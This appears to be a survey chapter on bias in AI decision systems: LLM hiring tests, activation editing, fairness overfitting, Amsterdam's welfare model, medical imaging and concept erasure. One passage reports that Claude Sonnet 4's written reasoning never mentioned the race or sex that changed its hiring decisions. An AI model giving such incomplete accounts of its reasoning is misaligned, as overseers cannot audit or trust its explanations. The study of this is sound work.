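Earlier studies had found that telling a model to ignore race and sex works well on CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, repeated those tests with four instructions and got the same result. In four open models, the interview rates of Black and white applicants differed by less than two percentage points.

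They then kept the instructions and added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In one model, Mistral Small 24B, the gap grew from 2 points to 11. With details from Meta's careers page, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Requiring the commercial models to reason first removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of candidates. (For that condition the researchers replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with an older version, because it rejected nearly everyone.)

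Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's page caused it, but deleting that language made little difference. Whatever the cause, an employer who had tested the instruction on CVs alone would have had no warning of the gap.

Instructions can also improve a score by making a model evasive. In their work on BBQ, Ramineni and colleagues tried a prompt that told models to rely on the text and watch for bias. When the text didn't contain the answer, the prompt cut Qwen3-14B's error rate from 1.30% to 0.16%. When the text did contain the answer, errors rose from 11.06% to 29.15%, mostly because the model answered "unknown". The prompt would have looked successful if it had been tested only on the first kind of question.

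### Editing race and gender inside the model

Karvonen and Marks propose changing the model's internal activations instead. They ran artificial decision prompts about people of different races and sexes through a model and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between two groups' averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction for race or for gender. At every layer and every word, the edit then moves the activations to a neutral point along that direction:

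v′ = v − (v · u − b) × u

Here v is the original activation, u is the direction (scaled to length 1), and b is the midpoint between the two groups. Suppose activations along the race direction average 6 for white applicants and 2 for Black applicants, so b is 4. Values of 7 and 1 along that direction both become 4.

This reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every realistic test, and usually to less than 1. It changed the overall acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points in the simple tests, but it can damage unrelated abilities.

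Karvonen and Marks's method closely resembles the one that failed to remove gender from word embeddings, but they tested it on the models' decisions rather than on the direction they had edited. They also removed the names from CVs and added membership of an alumni group, either at a historically Black university such as Howard or at a mostly white one such as Georgetown. Models favoured candidates from the historically Black universities. The edit reduced this gap too, even though its race direction came from prompts that had nothing to do with colleges, so it did more than suppress reactions to names.

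The evidence covers only open models, two racial groups and two sexes. Karvonen and Marks claim only to have neutralised the influence of race and gender on these decisions, not to have erased them from the models. The CV tests also lacked detailed job descriptions, and adding them might bring back a gap, as adding company details did.

### Whether written reasoning reveals the bias

Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 CVs on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when they changed the applicant's apparent race or sex. Neither race nor sex came up in any of its written reasoning. In 2026, Arcuschin and colleagues searched more widely and found many more unmentioned influences.

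*Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (Pearman, Osborne and colleagues, 2026) examined the reasoning and activations of five open models on questions about gender stereotypes. Every question lacked the information needed to answer it, so "cannot be determined" was always right. Telling Llama 8B to think step by step raised its share of right answers on the BBQ test from 43% to 76%, but on another test the same instruction lowered the share for QwQ, a model built for reasoning, from 85% to 68%. Some of the reasoning was logically coherent but still ended in a stereotyped answer.

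Pearman and colleagues also trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether it would choose the stereotype, its opposite or neither. Most probes did well, with or without step-by-step reasoning, and they concluded that gender bias remains embedded in the model. This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because a probe can predict an answer whenever the activations already contain it, whether or not a stereotype produced that answer.

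### Do hidden associations matter if the decisions are fair?

An association inside a model harms people only when it affects what happens to them. Some people therefore argue that auditors should measure the model's decisions under realistic conditions instead of testing its word associations.

The hiring results show that an association score is a poor guide to who will lose out in a particular task. The dialect and word tests would lead an employer to expect discrimination against Black applicants, and in Bai's tests GPT-4 did tend to recommend people with white-sounding names for executive jobs and people with Black-sounding names for secretarial ones. But when Karvonen and Marks used full CVs and company details, they found gaps in favor of Black applicants. The studies used different models and different signals of race, so both may be right.

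Bai and colleagues report that in GPT-4, each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. If the odds were even at a score of 0, a score of 1 would mean a discriminatory decision about 73% of the time. However, GPT-4 did both tasks in a single prompt, so its word pairings may have influenced the decision that followed. The researchers also acknowledge that their decision tasks closely resemble the word test. They recommend the test as a first indication of where to look for bias, since nobody can list every decision a model might make.

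That is a sensible use for it, because realistic tests also miss some biases. An employer who swaps the names on CVs written in standard English will not detect a prejudice against African American English. An auditor who has seen the dialect results could add cover letters in both dialects, which they might not otherwise think of.

### Telling removal from concealment

Two tests are most useful together. In the first, an auditor trains a new classifier on the corrected model's activations and checks whether it can still identify the trait in new data. In the second, the auditor checks whether the model's decisions still change with the trait under different conditions. The auditor can signal the trait through names, dialects or colleges, present one applicant or two, turn reasoning on or off, and set a generous or strict selection rate.

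| Can a fresh classifier recover the trait? | Do decisions change with it in new conditions? | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The correction removed the bias, as far as these tests can detect |
| Yes | No | The information remains, but these decisions don't depend on it |
| No | Yes | The classifier was too weak to find the trait |
| Yes | Yes | The correction hid the bias or only reduced it |

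An auditor could also retrain the corrected model briefly on a few biased examples. If it picked up the old bias much faster than a comparable model that had never had it, the correction probably left most of the bias in place. The tests should also cover traits the correction did not target, since *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* found that reducing one kind of bias frequently increased another.

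An outside auditor can rarely see a commercial model's activations, so for most purchased systems only the decision test is possible. An employer using such a system should run the test with its own job descriptions and instructions, and with the share of applicants it intends to interview.

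## Does a correction made in development hold up in use?

Developers correct a model using past records, but the model then makes decisions about new people. If the gap between groups in those records was partly due to chance, or if the new people differ from those in the records, the correction may do nothing or create a new bias.

### How noise becomes a group effect

Suppose a classifier's true acceptance rate is 50% for each of two groups. A developer tests it on 1,000 applicants from the first group and 40 from the second. The rates in the sample will differ somewhat by chance, and the typical size of that difference is

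√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 40) = 0.081

or about 8 percentage points. Almost all of this comes from the smaller group. A gap of more than 10 points will therefore appear about one time in five, even though the classifier treats both groups alike. With 1,000 applicants from each group, it would appear less than once in 100,000 tries.

Suppose that scores in both groups range evenly from 0 to 100 and the cut-off is 50. In the sample, 500 of the 1,000 people in the first group pass, but only 15 of the 40 in the second do. The second group's impact ratio is 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule, so the developer lowers that group's cut-off to about 40, which lets 20 of the 40 pass. The tool then reports equal selection rates, but the correction has created a real gap of 10 percentage points, because 60% of the second group's future applicants will pass, compared with 50% of the first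 group's.

The developer could have caught this mistake with a significance test, since z is only 1.55 here, below the usual threshold of 1.96. Reweighing the training data can lead to the same mistake, because its weights would depend on the same 40 people.

### Summaries that overstate the differences

When a tool compares many groups, it usually condenses the results into one number, such as the difference between the best-treated and worst-treated groups. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six such summaries, including ones that AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn calculate. All six overstated the true differences on average. Luck raises some groups' results and lowers others', and the summaries count both as disparity. For the variance, a standard measure of spread, the size of the error is easy to write down:

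expected measured variance = true variance between groups + average variance due to sampling

Suppose a model is 80% accurate for each of 100 groups, and the developer tests it on 50 people from each. The true variance between groups is zero, but sampling adds 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 50 = 0.0032. The groups will seem to differ from the average by about 5.7 percentage points (the square root of 0.0032). This sampling error can also mislead a developer about which trait needs attention. If the same people are divided into 40 language groups but only 15 age bands, the model may seem more biased by language because the language groups are smaller.

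Lum and colleagues correct for this by estimating the sampling variance and subtracting it. For confidence intervals, they subtract about twice as much, because the usual method, bootstrapping, draws many new samples from the existing one, which roughly doubles the noise. In simulations with no true differences between groups, the ordinary 95% intervals never included zero, while the corrected ones did in more than 99% of runs.

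Lum and colleagues then trained a model on census data to predict high incomes and compared its true positive rates across five racial groups and eight age groups. The ordinary intervals indicated definite disparities by both race and age, but the corrected intervals included zero. The data can't support a finding of either bias or fairness, because the oldest age group made up only 0.1% of the test data, or about 15 people. Dropping the smallest groups would reduce the noise, but as Lum and colleagues point out, it would also exclude people who may already be marginalised.

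### Fairness overfitting

A model overfits when it learns accidents of its training data that don't recur in new data. Its accuracy then looks better in training than in use. The same can happen to a fairness metric. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, measure the problem like this:

fairness generalization error = average gap on new data − gap on training data

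For demographic parity, the gap is the absolute difference between the model's average predictions for the two groups. If the gap is 1 percentage point in training and averages 6 on new data, the error is 5 points.

Researchers trained neural networks on ProPublica's COMPAS records in the ordinary way and with three different penalties for gaps between men and women. All four methods overfit, especially with few training records. Some penalties made the error slightly smaller than in ordinary training, but others made it larger, in some cases twice as large.

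A model with a larger error, meaning a larger rise in the gap between training and new data, can still be the fairer one. Suppose a penalty cuts the gap to 0 in training and it rises to 4 points on new data, while ordinary training gives a gap of 10 points that rises to 12. The penalised model has the larger error, 4 points against 2, but it is fairer on new data. However, a developer who looks only at its training figures may think the gap has gone.

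Small or unequal groups make the problem worse because each person in a small group has more influence on the gap. If the groups have n₁ and n₂ members, replacing one person's record can change the gap by at most

1 ÷ (n₁ + 2) + 1 ÷ (n₂ + 2)

The 2s keep the formula working if a group is empty. With 500 people in each group, the limit is 0.4 percentage points. With 960 in one and 40 in the other, it is 2.5 points, so a training procedure can close a gap by adapting to a handful of people. Laakom and colleagues proved an upper bound on the fairness generalization error. The bound rises with this limit and with how much the trained model depends on the particular people in its training data. For equalized odds, the bound depends on the smallest combination of group and outcome. If only 10 of the 40 people were qualified, those 10 would largely determine it.

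Fairness can drop much more than accuracy between training and test data. *FIFA* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that, for networks trained on a collection of celebrity photographs called CelebA, the gap between training and test data was more than ten times as large for equalized odds as for the overall error rate. The overall error rate averages over everyone, so a few errors in a small group barely change it.

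### When there is nothing left to correct

Large neural networks can fit their training data almost perfectly. If a network gets every training case right, both groups have a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0%. A constraint on error rates is then satisfied already, and its penalty is zero, however unequally the network treats new people. (A constraint on selection rates could still have an effect, since a network that reproduces its labels also reproduces any gap in them.)

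Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, tested this on about 223,000 chest X-rays. They trained networks to detect five conditions, with and without penalties for treating men and women differently, and compared the AUCs for the two sexes. The table shows the average gap between them.

| Training method | Training images | Validation images | Test images |
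|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Penalty for unequal loss | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Penalty for unequal error rates | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Penalty for unequal selection rates | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |

The gap was already close to zero in ordinary training, so the penalties had almost nothing to reduce. On the test images, two of the three penalties seem to have made the model less fair than no penalty.

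However, the test set had only 234 images, while the validation set had roughly 45,000. On the validation set, no penalty changed the average gap by more than 0.004. Some of the large gaps on the test images may therefore be the kind of noise that Lum and colleagues describe. The results are good evidence that the penalties did little, but weaker evidence that they did harm.

The same team's face recognition experiment is more convincing. Its ordinary network recognised men more accurately than women, even though 56% of the people in the training data were women. The researchers then trained a network to separate women's faces from one another by a wider margin. On new photographs of people in the training data, the gap between men and women fell from 6.3 percentage points to 1.4. On photographs of 1,000 people who were not in the training data, the gap rose from 4.2 points to 8.1, because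 accuracy for women dropped from 90.7% to 85.7%. Testing only on people in the training data would have missed this increase.

### Remedies and their measured effect

One remedy is to enforce the constraint on data that the model didn't train on. Cotter and colleagues treated constrained training as a game between two players and gave each player half of the training data. The first player fitted the model to one half, and the second used the other half to set the size of the penalty for violating the constraint.

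One test of this method used the COMPAS records and limited how far any group's true positive rate could exceed the overall rate. With no constraint, the model exceeded the limit by 4.6 percentage points on new data. Ordinary constrained training produced a model that met the limit on the training data but still exceeded it by 3.8 points on new data. Splitting the data cut the excess to 0.4 points but raised the error rate from 35.3% to 37.8%, partly because the model had only half as many cases to learn from. The method also reduced violations in two of the other three datasets tested, but made almost no difference in the third.

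Cherepanova and colleagues had less success with held-out data. When they applied the penalties to held-out X-rays, the average gap on the test images was between 0.054 and 0.091, compared with 0.047 for ordinary training. This is probably because they let the whole network adapt to the held-out images, so it could overfit those too. In Cotter's method, the held-out data determine only one number for each constraint, which leaves much less room for overfitting.

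Another remedy is to correct only a small part of the network. In *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*, Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023) trained a network in the ordinary way to recognise blond hair in the CelebA photographs. They then froze everything except the last layer, which turns the network's description of a picture into an answer. Because blond men make up only about 1% of the pictures, they also assembled a balanced set of 6,276 images, with equal numbers of blond and non-blond men and women. The gap in the table is the difference between men and women in either the true positive rate or the false positive rate, whichever is larger.

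| What the developer retrained | Gap in training | Gap on new images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, with a fairness constraint | 0.0 points | 49.9 points | 91.4% |
| Last layer only | 30.8 points | 32.7 points | 91.3% |
| Last layer, balanced images | 10.0 points | 20.7 points | 90.8% |
| Last layer, with a fairness constraint | 17.7 points | 15.3 points | 90.1% |
| Last layer, balanced images and a fairness constraint | 3.1 points | 10.7 points | 89.2% |

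The first row is an extreme case of fairness overfitting, with a perfect result in training and a gap of 50 points afterwards. Combining all three changes reduced that gap to 10.7 points and lowered accuracy by about two points. The 10.7 is a rough estimate, because the CelebA test set contains only 180 pictures of blond men. Retraining only the last layer doesn't always help by itself. On a second collection of faces, it left the gap at 15.2 points, compared with 14.1 for the whole network, while all three changes together cut it to 2.6.

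Balancing can also help while a network trains. Laakom and colleagues used equal numbers of men and women in each batch, the small set of cases a network learns from at each step. With 2,500 COMPAS records, this cut the gap on new data from 2.6 percentage points to 0.3 for one penalty and from 9.8 to 0.8 for another, but only from 13.6 to 12.6 for a third. The benefit was smaller with fewer records. With 250, the first penalty's gap fell only from 5.6 points to 4.2, probably because showing a network the same few people more often doesn't provide information about anyone else.

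Deng and colleagues require the network to keep its decision boundary further from the training cases in small subgroups. The network can then classify a new member of such a subgroup correctly even if that member differs somewhat from the few in the training data.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

One of the best-documented cases comes from Amsterdam, where a correction to a welfare model seemed to work in development but not in use. When someone applies for welfare in the city, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the first screening, so that the city could investigate fewer people and find real errors in a higher proportion of investigations.

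Much of the evidence comes from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by investigative journalists who obtained the model's code and had the city run tests for them. The model, Smart Check, used 15 features to score each application and flagged those scoring above 0.56. The features included previous benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as likely proxies such as postcodes. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations.

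For its fairness metric, the city chose the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged:

false positive share = people wrongly flagged ÷ everyone in the group

The city tried the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also checked its caseworkers and found roughly the opposite pattern, since they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

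The city then reweighted the training data by nationality. Among people whose applications had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. It did the reverse for everyone else. It did not correct for any other trait. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. However, the reweighting widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, leaving the parents worse off.

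In internal tests, the model also seemed about 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city wrote in *Researchworthiness*, the public Algorithm Register entry on Smart Check, that the model treated groups more equally than current practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics. A council of welfare recipients and their advocates had asked the city to stop in March 2022. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, warned that a model corrected for migration background might still discriminate against migrant women.

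The city ran a live pilot in 2023, from April to July according to the Algorithm Register, or from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications with real problems.

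In November 2023 the city ended the project, which had cost roughly €500,000 plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. The pilot's manager had wanted another 12 months of testing. Applications went back to the caseworkers, and the city had measured but not corrected the caseworkers' bias against women and Dutch nationals.

### Why the bias may have reversed

Fairness overfitting is one possible explanation. The city had only 3,400 cases, and the reweighing may have suited those cases better than later ones. But a model with 15 features can memorise less of its training data than a large neural network can. Overfitting also doesn't easily explain the reversal between men and women, since the city had never tried to correct for sex.

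The new bias may also have arisen because people who applied in 2023 differed from those who applied in 2021. Both groups differed from the training data, in which more than half of the cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports suggests that this mismatch made the threshold too low, which would explain why the model flagged so many people. Raising the threshold could have fixed that, but wouldn't necessarily have removed the new bias.

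The city's metric also depends on how common errors are in each group. Suppose a model always flags 30% of people whose applications are in order. The false positive share would be 15% of the whole group if half of its applications had errors, but 27% if only a tenth did. If errors became rarer among women or Dutch applicants between 2021 and 2023, their false positive share would have risen even if the model worked exactly as before.

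The labels may also have shifted, since the city admitted that deciding whether an application deserved investigation was open to interpretation. If investigators in the pilot were more lenient towards women, they would have cleared more of the women whom the model flagged, and the figures would count those women as wrongly flagged. The pilot's results resemble the earlier pattern in the caseworkers' mistakes, which may reflect how people judged the cases or may be a coincidence.

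Finally, the numbers were small. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 120 of the men and 146 of the women. Women would then be 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but the z-score would be 1.75, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twelve. If the model wrongly flagged 240 men and 293 women, the ratio would be the same, but the z-score would be 2.8, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. The 22% figure alone doesn't distinguish between these cases.

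The available data can't show which explanation is right, and several may be true at once. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists received only totals. The city also couldn't reproduce its original split between training and test data, which makes it difficult for outsiders to confirm that the model wasn't trained on the cases where it looked fair.

### Corrections that fail at another hospital

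Medical imaging allows a larger test, because researchers can train a model on one hospital's images and try it on another's. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, using a standard method and five others meant to make models fairer or more robust. They then tested the models on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

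The corrections worked on new patients from the Boston data. An ordinary model for detecting enlarged hearts had false negative rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Some corrected models closed this gap and remained about as accurate overall.

To test whether fairness carried over to other hospitals, the researchers correlated the models' fairness gaps in Boston with their gaps elsewhere for 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a patient trait. For fluid around the lungs and age, the correlation was 0.98, so the models that were fairest in Boston were also the fairest elsewhere. For collapsed lungs and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so the models that looked fairest in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Five of the 16 correlations were negative, and three were weakly positive. Overall accuracy carried over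 well in every combination, so a hospital could confirm that a purchased model was still accurate and easily miss that it was no longer fair.

In one example, a model trained on X-rays from Stanford to recognise healthy patients called sick women and sick men healthy at almost the same rate there. At a hospital in Boston, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and only 0.8 for men. The gap came from the move to a new hospital, not from any change to the model.

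Yang and colleagues also looked for a better way to choose a model when the developer has data from only one hospital. On average over 42 combinations of hospital data, diagnosis and trait, models whose activations contained the least information about patients' traits stayed fairer at other hospitals than models chosen for the smallest fairness gap. Of the training methods, an adversarial one did best. This is useful guidance, but the paper's p-values, one of them below 10⁻⁹⁰, make it look more certain than it is. They appear to come from comparing 1,000 random resamples of the results, so more resamples would have made them smaller without adding any hospitals.

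Hospitals often have little information to help them check for such failures. *The role of multimodality in clinical disease diagnosis*, a review of models that combine several kinds of medical data, describes the same weakness in models trained at a single centre, which may rely on local details such as scanner type. Most studies, it adds, report only overall performance and not results for separate groups of patients. According to Yang and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration doesn't require developers to test clinical AI models on outside data.

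### Checks before and after release

Before altering a model, a developer can calculate a confidence interval for the gap. In the example with 40 applicants from the second group, the gap in the sample was 12.5 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about −3 to 28 points, so the second group might be at a serious disadvantage or slightly ahead. The developer would need roughly 620 applicants from the second group to measure a gap to within 5 points either way. With only 40, it is usually better to collect more data, or look for a cause in the individual cases, before moving a cut-off.

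The developer needs to test the corrected model on data that played no part in the correction. That means dividing the records into three portions, one to train the model, one to set the correction and one to test the result. If the developer adjusts the model after seeing the test result and retests it on the same people, their data has become part of the correction. If the model will be used in a new hospital or city, at least some of the test cases have to come from there.

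A test covers only the people in it, so the developer also has to monitor the model after release. But if the developer tests for a gap every month at the usual 5% threshold, the probability of at least one false alarm in a year is 46% (1 − 0.95¹²). Altering the model after each alarm would mean correcting noise again, so it is better to confirm a gap on the next month's cases first. Monitoring also requires outcomes for people the model did not select, so a welfare office would need to randomly check unflagged applications, like the random home visits in the Dutch student grants case.

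A city in Amsterdam's position could learn more by running the original model and the corrected one on the same new applications, without consequences for the applicants. Two investigators would judge each case separately, without knowing which model had flagged it. If only the corrected model wrongly flagged more women than men, the reweighing was probably the cause, but if both models did, it probably wasn't. If the investigators often disagreed about the same application, the city would need a clearer definition of an error before relying on either model's results.

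## Does altering a model remove more than the bias?

A correction that holds up on new data may still have damaged other parts of what the model learned. The information a model stores about sex or race often overlaps with what it needs for its task, so removing that information can also remove some of what the task requires. The clearest evidence comes from concept removal, which edits a model's internal activations until a probe can no longer detect a trait in them.

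### How concept removal works

One widely studied method, iterative null-space projection, has four steps:

- Run many texts through the model and record its activations, along with the trait of the person each text describes.
- Train a linear probe, whose weighted total predicts the trait. A positive total might mean "man".
- Project out the direction the probe uses, so that its total is zero for everyone.
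- Train a new probe on the edited activations and repeat until no probe does better than chance.

If z is a list of activations and w is the list of the probe's weights, the third step is

z′ = z − [(z · w) ÷ (w · w)] × w

In the early work on word embeddings, researchers chose the direction themselves. Here the direction depends on how the probe trains, and *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) shows how that can go wrong. Its diagram has one axis for profession and one for gender, but the example is easier to follow with numbers.

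Suppose a model reads biographies and stores two numbers for each person. The first is positive for surgeons and negative for nurses, and the second is positive for men and negative for women. A classifier that predicts profession from the first number alone does not use gender.

The ideal probe for gender would use only the second number, but common training methods pick the boundary with the widest gap between the two groups. Suppose the man nearest the boundary is at (0.5, 1) and the woman nearest it is at (−0.5, −1). They are 2 apart on the gender axis but 2.24 apart along the line that joins them, so training tilts the probe towards that line and w becomes (1, 2). For a male surgeon at (1, 3), the probe's total is 1 + 6 = 7, and w · w is 5. The projection subtracts 7/5 = 1.4 times (1, 2), which moves him to (−0.4, 0.2).

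| | Before | After | Predicted profession after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male surgeon | (1, 3) | (−0.4, 0.2) | Nurse |
| Female surgeon | (1, −3) | (2, −1) | Surgeon |
| Male nurse | (−1, 3) | (−2, 1) | Nurse |
| Female nurse | (−1, −3) | (0.4, −0.2) | Surgeon |

Removing gender has made a previously fair classifier sort people by gender. The classifier itself has not changed, but it now labels both men nurses and both women surgeons.

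Kumar and colleagues proved that this can happen even when the trait's own activations identify it perfectly. The probe still picks up task information if that information also separates the cases nearest the boundary. Further rounds of probing and projection can't repair the damage. In the example, a second probe could still separate men from women by the sign of the first number, and projecting out its direction would move everyone to (0, 0).

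### What happened as the correlation rose

The proofs assume that task and trait occupy separate activations, which is tidier than most real networks, so Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments without that assumption. They used four tasks, each with a trait to remove:

- whether one sentence contradicts another (trait: negation words such as "never")
- whether a tweet is positive (trait: the author's race)
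- whether a tweet mentions another user (trait: the author's gender)
- whether an artificial sentence contains a number word (trait: the sentence's length)

The researchers first trained classifiers on examples that all had the same value of the trait, so the classifiers had no reason to use it. A good removal method would have left these classifiers unchanged. They then varied how often the task label and the trait went together, starting from 50% of examples, where the two are uncorrelated.

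On the contradiction task, accuracy fell to chance at every correlation above 50%. On both Twitter tasks, it fell below 60%. On the artificial task, it always eventually fell to 50%, and sooner when the correlation was higher. Stopping early didn't help. At a correlation of 80%, accuracy on the artificial task dropped around the seventh round, and by then changing a sentence's length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

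Adversarial training also did badly. Other researchers had already found that it left traits recoverable. It made the contradiction classifier depend less on negation words, but made no significant difference on the Twitter tasks. When applied to a classifier that hardly used negation words, it caused the classifier to start using them.

Here, removing a trait lowered accuracy in models that weren't using it. This weakens the common inference that a model was using a trait if removing it makes the model less accurate. Unchanged accuracy is more informative, and accuracy barely changed when researchers removed race from the activations of chest X-ray models.

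### Smaller edits and what they guarantee

Later methods are designed to do less damage. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that linear classifiers can predict a trait no better than guessing if and only if every group has the same average activations. Their edit makes the averages equal in one step instead of dozens of rounds, and it moves the activations as little as possible, measured by squared distance.

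Suppose 100 people have the "before" numbers in the table: 40 male surgeons, 10 female surgeons, 10 male nurses and 40 female nurses. The men average (0.6, 3) and the women (−0.6, −3). LEACE subtracts (0.6, 3) from every man and adds it to every woman. All the gender numbers become 0, and the profession numbers become:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Nurses | −1.6 | −0.4 |

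The original classifier still gets every profession right, and men and women now both average zero. But among surgeons, the scores now distinguish women (1.6) from men (0.4). Male surgeons are also closer to female nurses than before (0.8 apart instead of 2), so the classifier would confuse the two groups more often if the data were messier.

Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove gender from the activations of BERT, an early language model. A classifier used these activations to predict people's professions from short biographies. Its accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the typical gap between the true positive rates of men and women fell from 19.8 percentage points to 8.4. When the researchers refitted the classifier to the edited activations, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 15.8 points. LEACE makes the average activations of men and women equal across the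 whole dataset, not within each profession, so a refitted classifier can still treat male and female surgeons differently.

The guarantee also covers only the data used to calculate the edit, and it doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method could hide a trait from every classifier without destroying useful information, unless the developer knows in detail how the data arose.

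Even the smallest edit may remove something the task needs. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) adds a second requirement, that the activations keep exactly the same covariance with the task label. This can help when the developer keeps the existing classifier, as is usual with language models. But the paper also proves that a new linear classifier trained without a penalty on large weights will make the same predictions as it would after LEACE.

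Part of the loss is unavoidable whenever the trait and the task are correlated. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows that perfectly removing a trait A from data X leaves at most H(X|A) of information, which is the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known. If the data recorded only the professions of the 100 people above, it would hold 1 bit of information per person, and at most 0.72 bits could survive the removal of sex. If every surgeon were a man and every nurse a woman, removing sex would also remove all the information about profession.

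*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for linear methods. If the trait and the task are associated, any linear edit that hides the trait across the whole population but keeps some linear information about the task must leave the trait detectable within at least one task group. The difference between 0.4 and 1.6 among surgeons is an example.

### Spillover to biases nobody targeted

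Correcting one bias can change others. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* tested four techniques on ten language models. Two project out a bias direction, one at a single layer and the other at the last five layers. The third edits some weights, and the fourth adds an instruction to the prompt. Each experiment targeted one of four kinds of stereotype (race, religion, gender or profession) and then measured all four.

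The measurements came from StereoSet, a set of test items that each offer a stereotyped sentence, an anti-stereotyped one and an irrelevant one. The benchmark combines coherence and bias in a single score:

score = coherence × min(S, 100 − S) ÷ 50

Coherence is the percentage of items on which the model assigns a relevant sentence a higher probability than the irrelevant one, and S is the percentage on which it assigns the stereotype a higher probability than the anti-stereotype. A model with a coherence of 90 and an S of 60 scores 90 × 40 ÷ 50 = 72. If a correction brings S to the ideal value of 50 but coherence drops to 70, the score falls to 70.

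In 160 experiments, the score for the targeted stereotype improved significantly in only 20.6% of cases. Among 480 measurements of untargeted stereotypes, 31.5% got significantly worse. Techniques aimed at racial bias lowered the average score for race by 1.7 points and the score for profession by 3.2. Weight editing reduced the targeted stereotype most reliably, in 72.5% of runs, compared with 35% for projection at one layer. But weight editing also had the most variable effects, and in one run coherence fell by more than 20%. Average coherence fell in seven of the ten models.

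The reported percentages show that side effects are common, but they don't establish the paper's conclusion that the majority of runs caused significant harm. A lower score can also mean that the model became less coherent rather than more biased. The models were small, with 1 to 7 billion parameters (weights), and the smaller ones generally lost more coherence, so large commercial models may be affected less. The paper used only one benchmark, which had just 78 items on religion, the category where some of the largest changes appeared.

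A second benchmark gives partly similar results. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to prefer the right answers to questions about gender in BBQ, then tested them on nine traits. Overall accuracy improved on most traits. But when the question didn't contain enough information to answer, all three models did significantly worse on physical appearance, and results for sexual orientation and disability also got worse.

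Correcting some biases can also reduce others. In *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026), a correction for gender and race also shifted scores for religion, nationality, physical appearance and social class. On CrowS-Pairs, where 50 on a 100-point scale means no preference, BERT's overall score fell from 60.5 to 51.9. A smaller model's score fell from 58.2 to 46.2, so it now leans slightly towards anti-stereotypes. Different biases seem to share some of the same mechanisms in these models, so changing one usually affects the others.

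### When a model learns to ignore differences that matter

In February 2024 Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people. When asked for German soldiers of the Second World War, the chatbot had drawn some of them as Black and Asian. Google explained that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The tuning addressed a real problem, since image generators tend to draw most people as white, but it also made some of Gemini's images historically inaccurate.

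Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, treat the Gemini images as a symptom of a wider problem. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 could give a perfect score to a model that always treats groups the same. But treating groups differently is sometimes allowed or even required. A synagogue may restrict its search for an executive director to Jews, and an American shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap.

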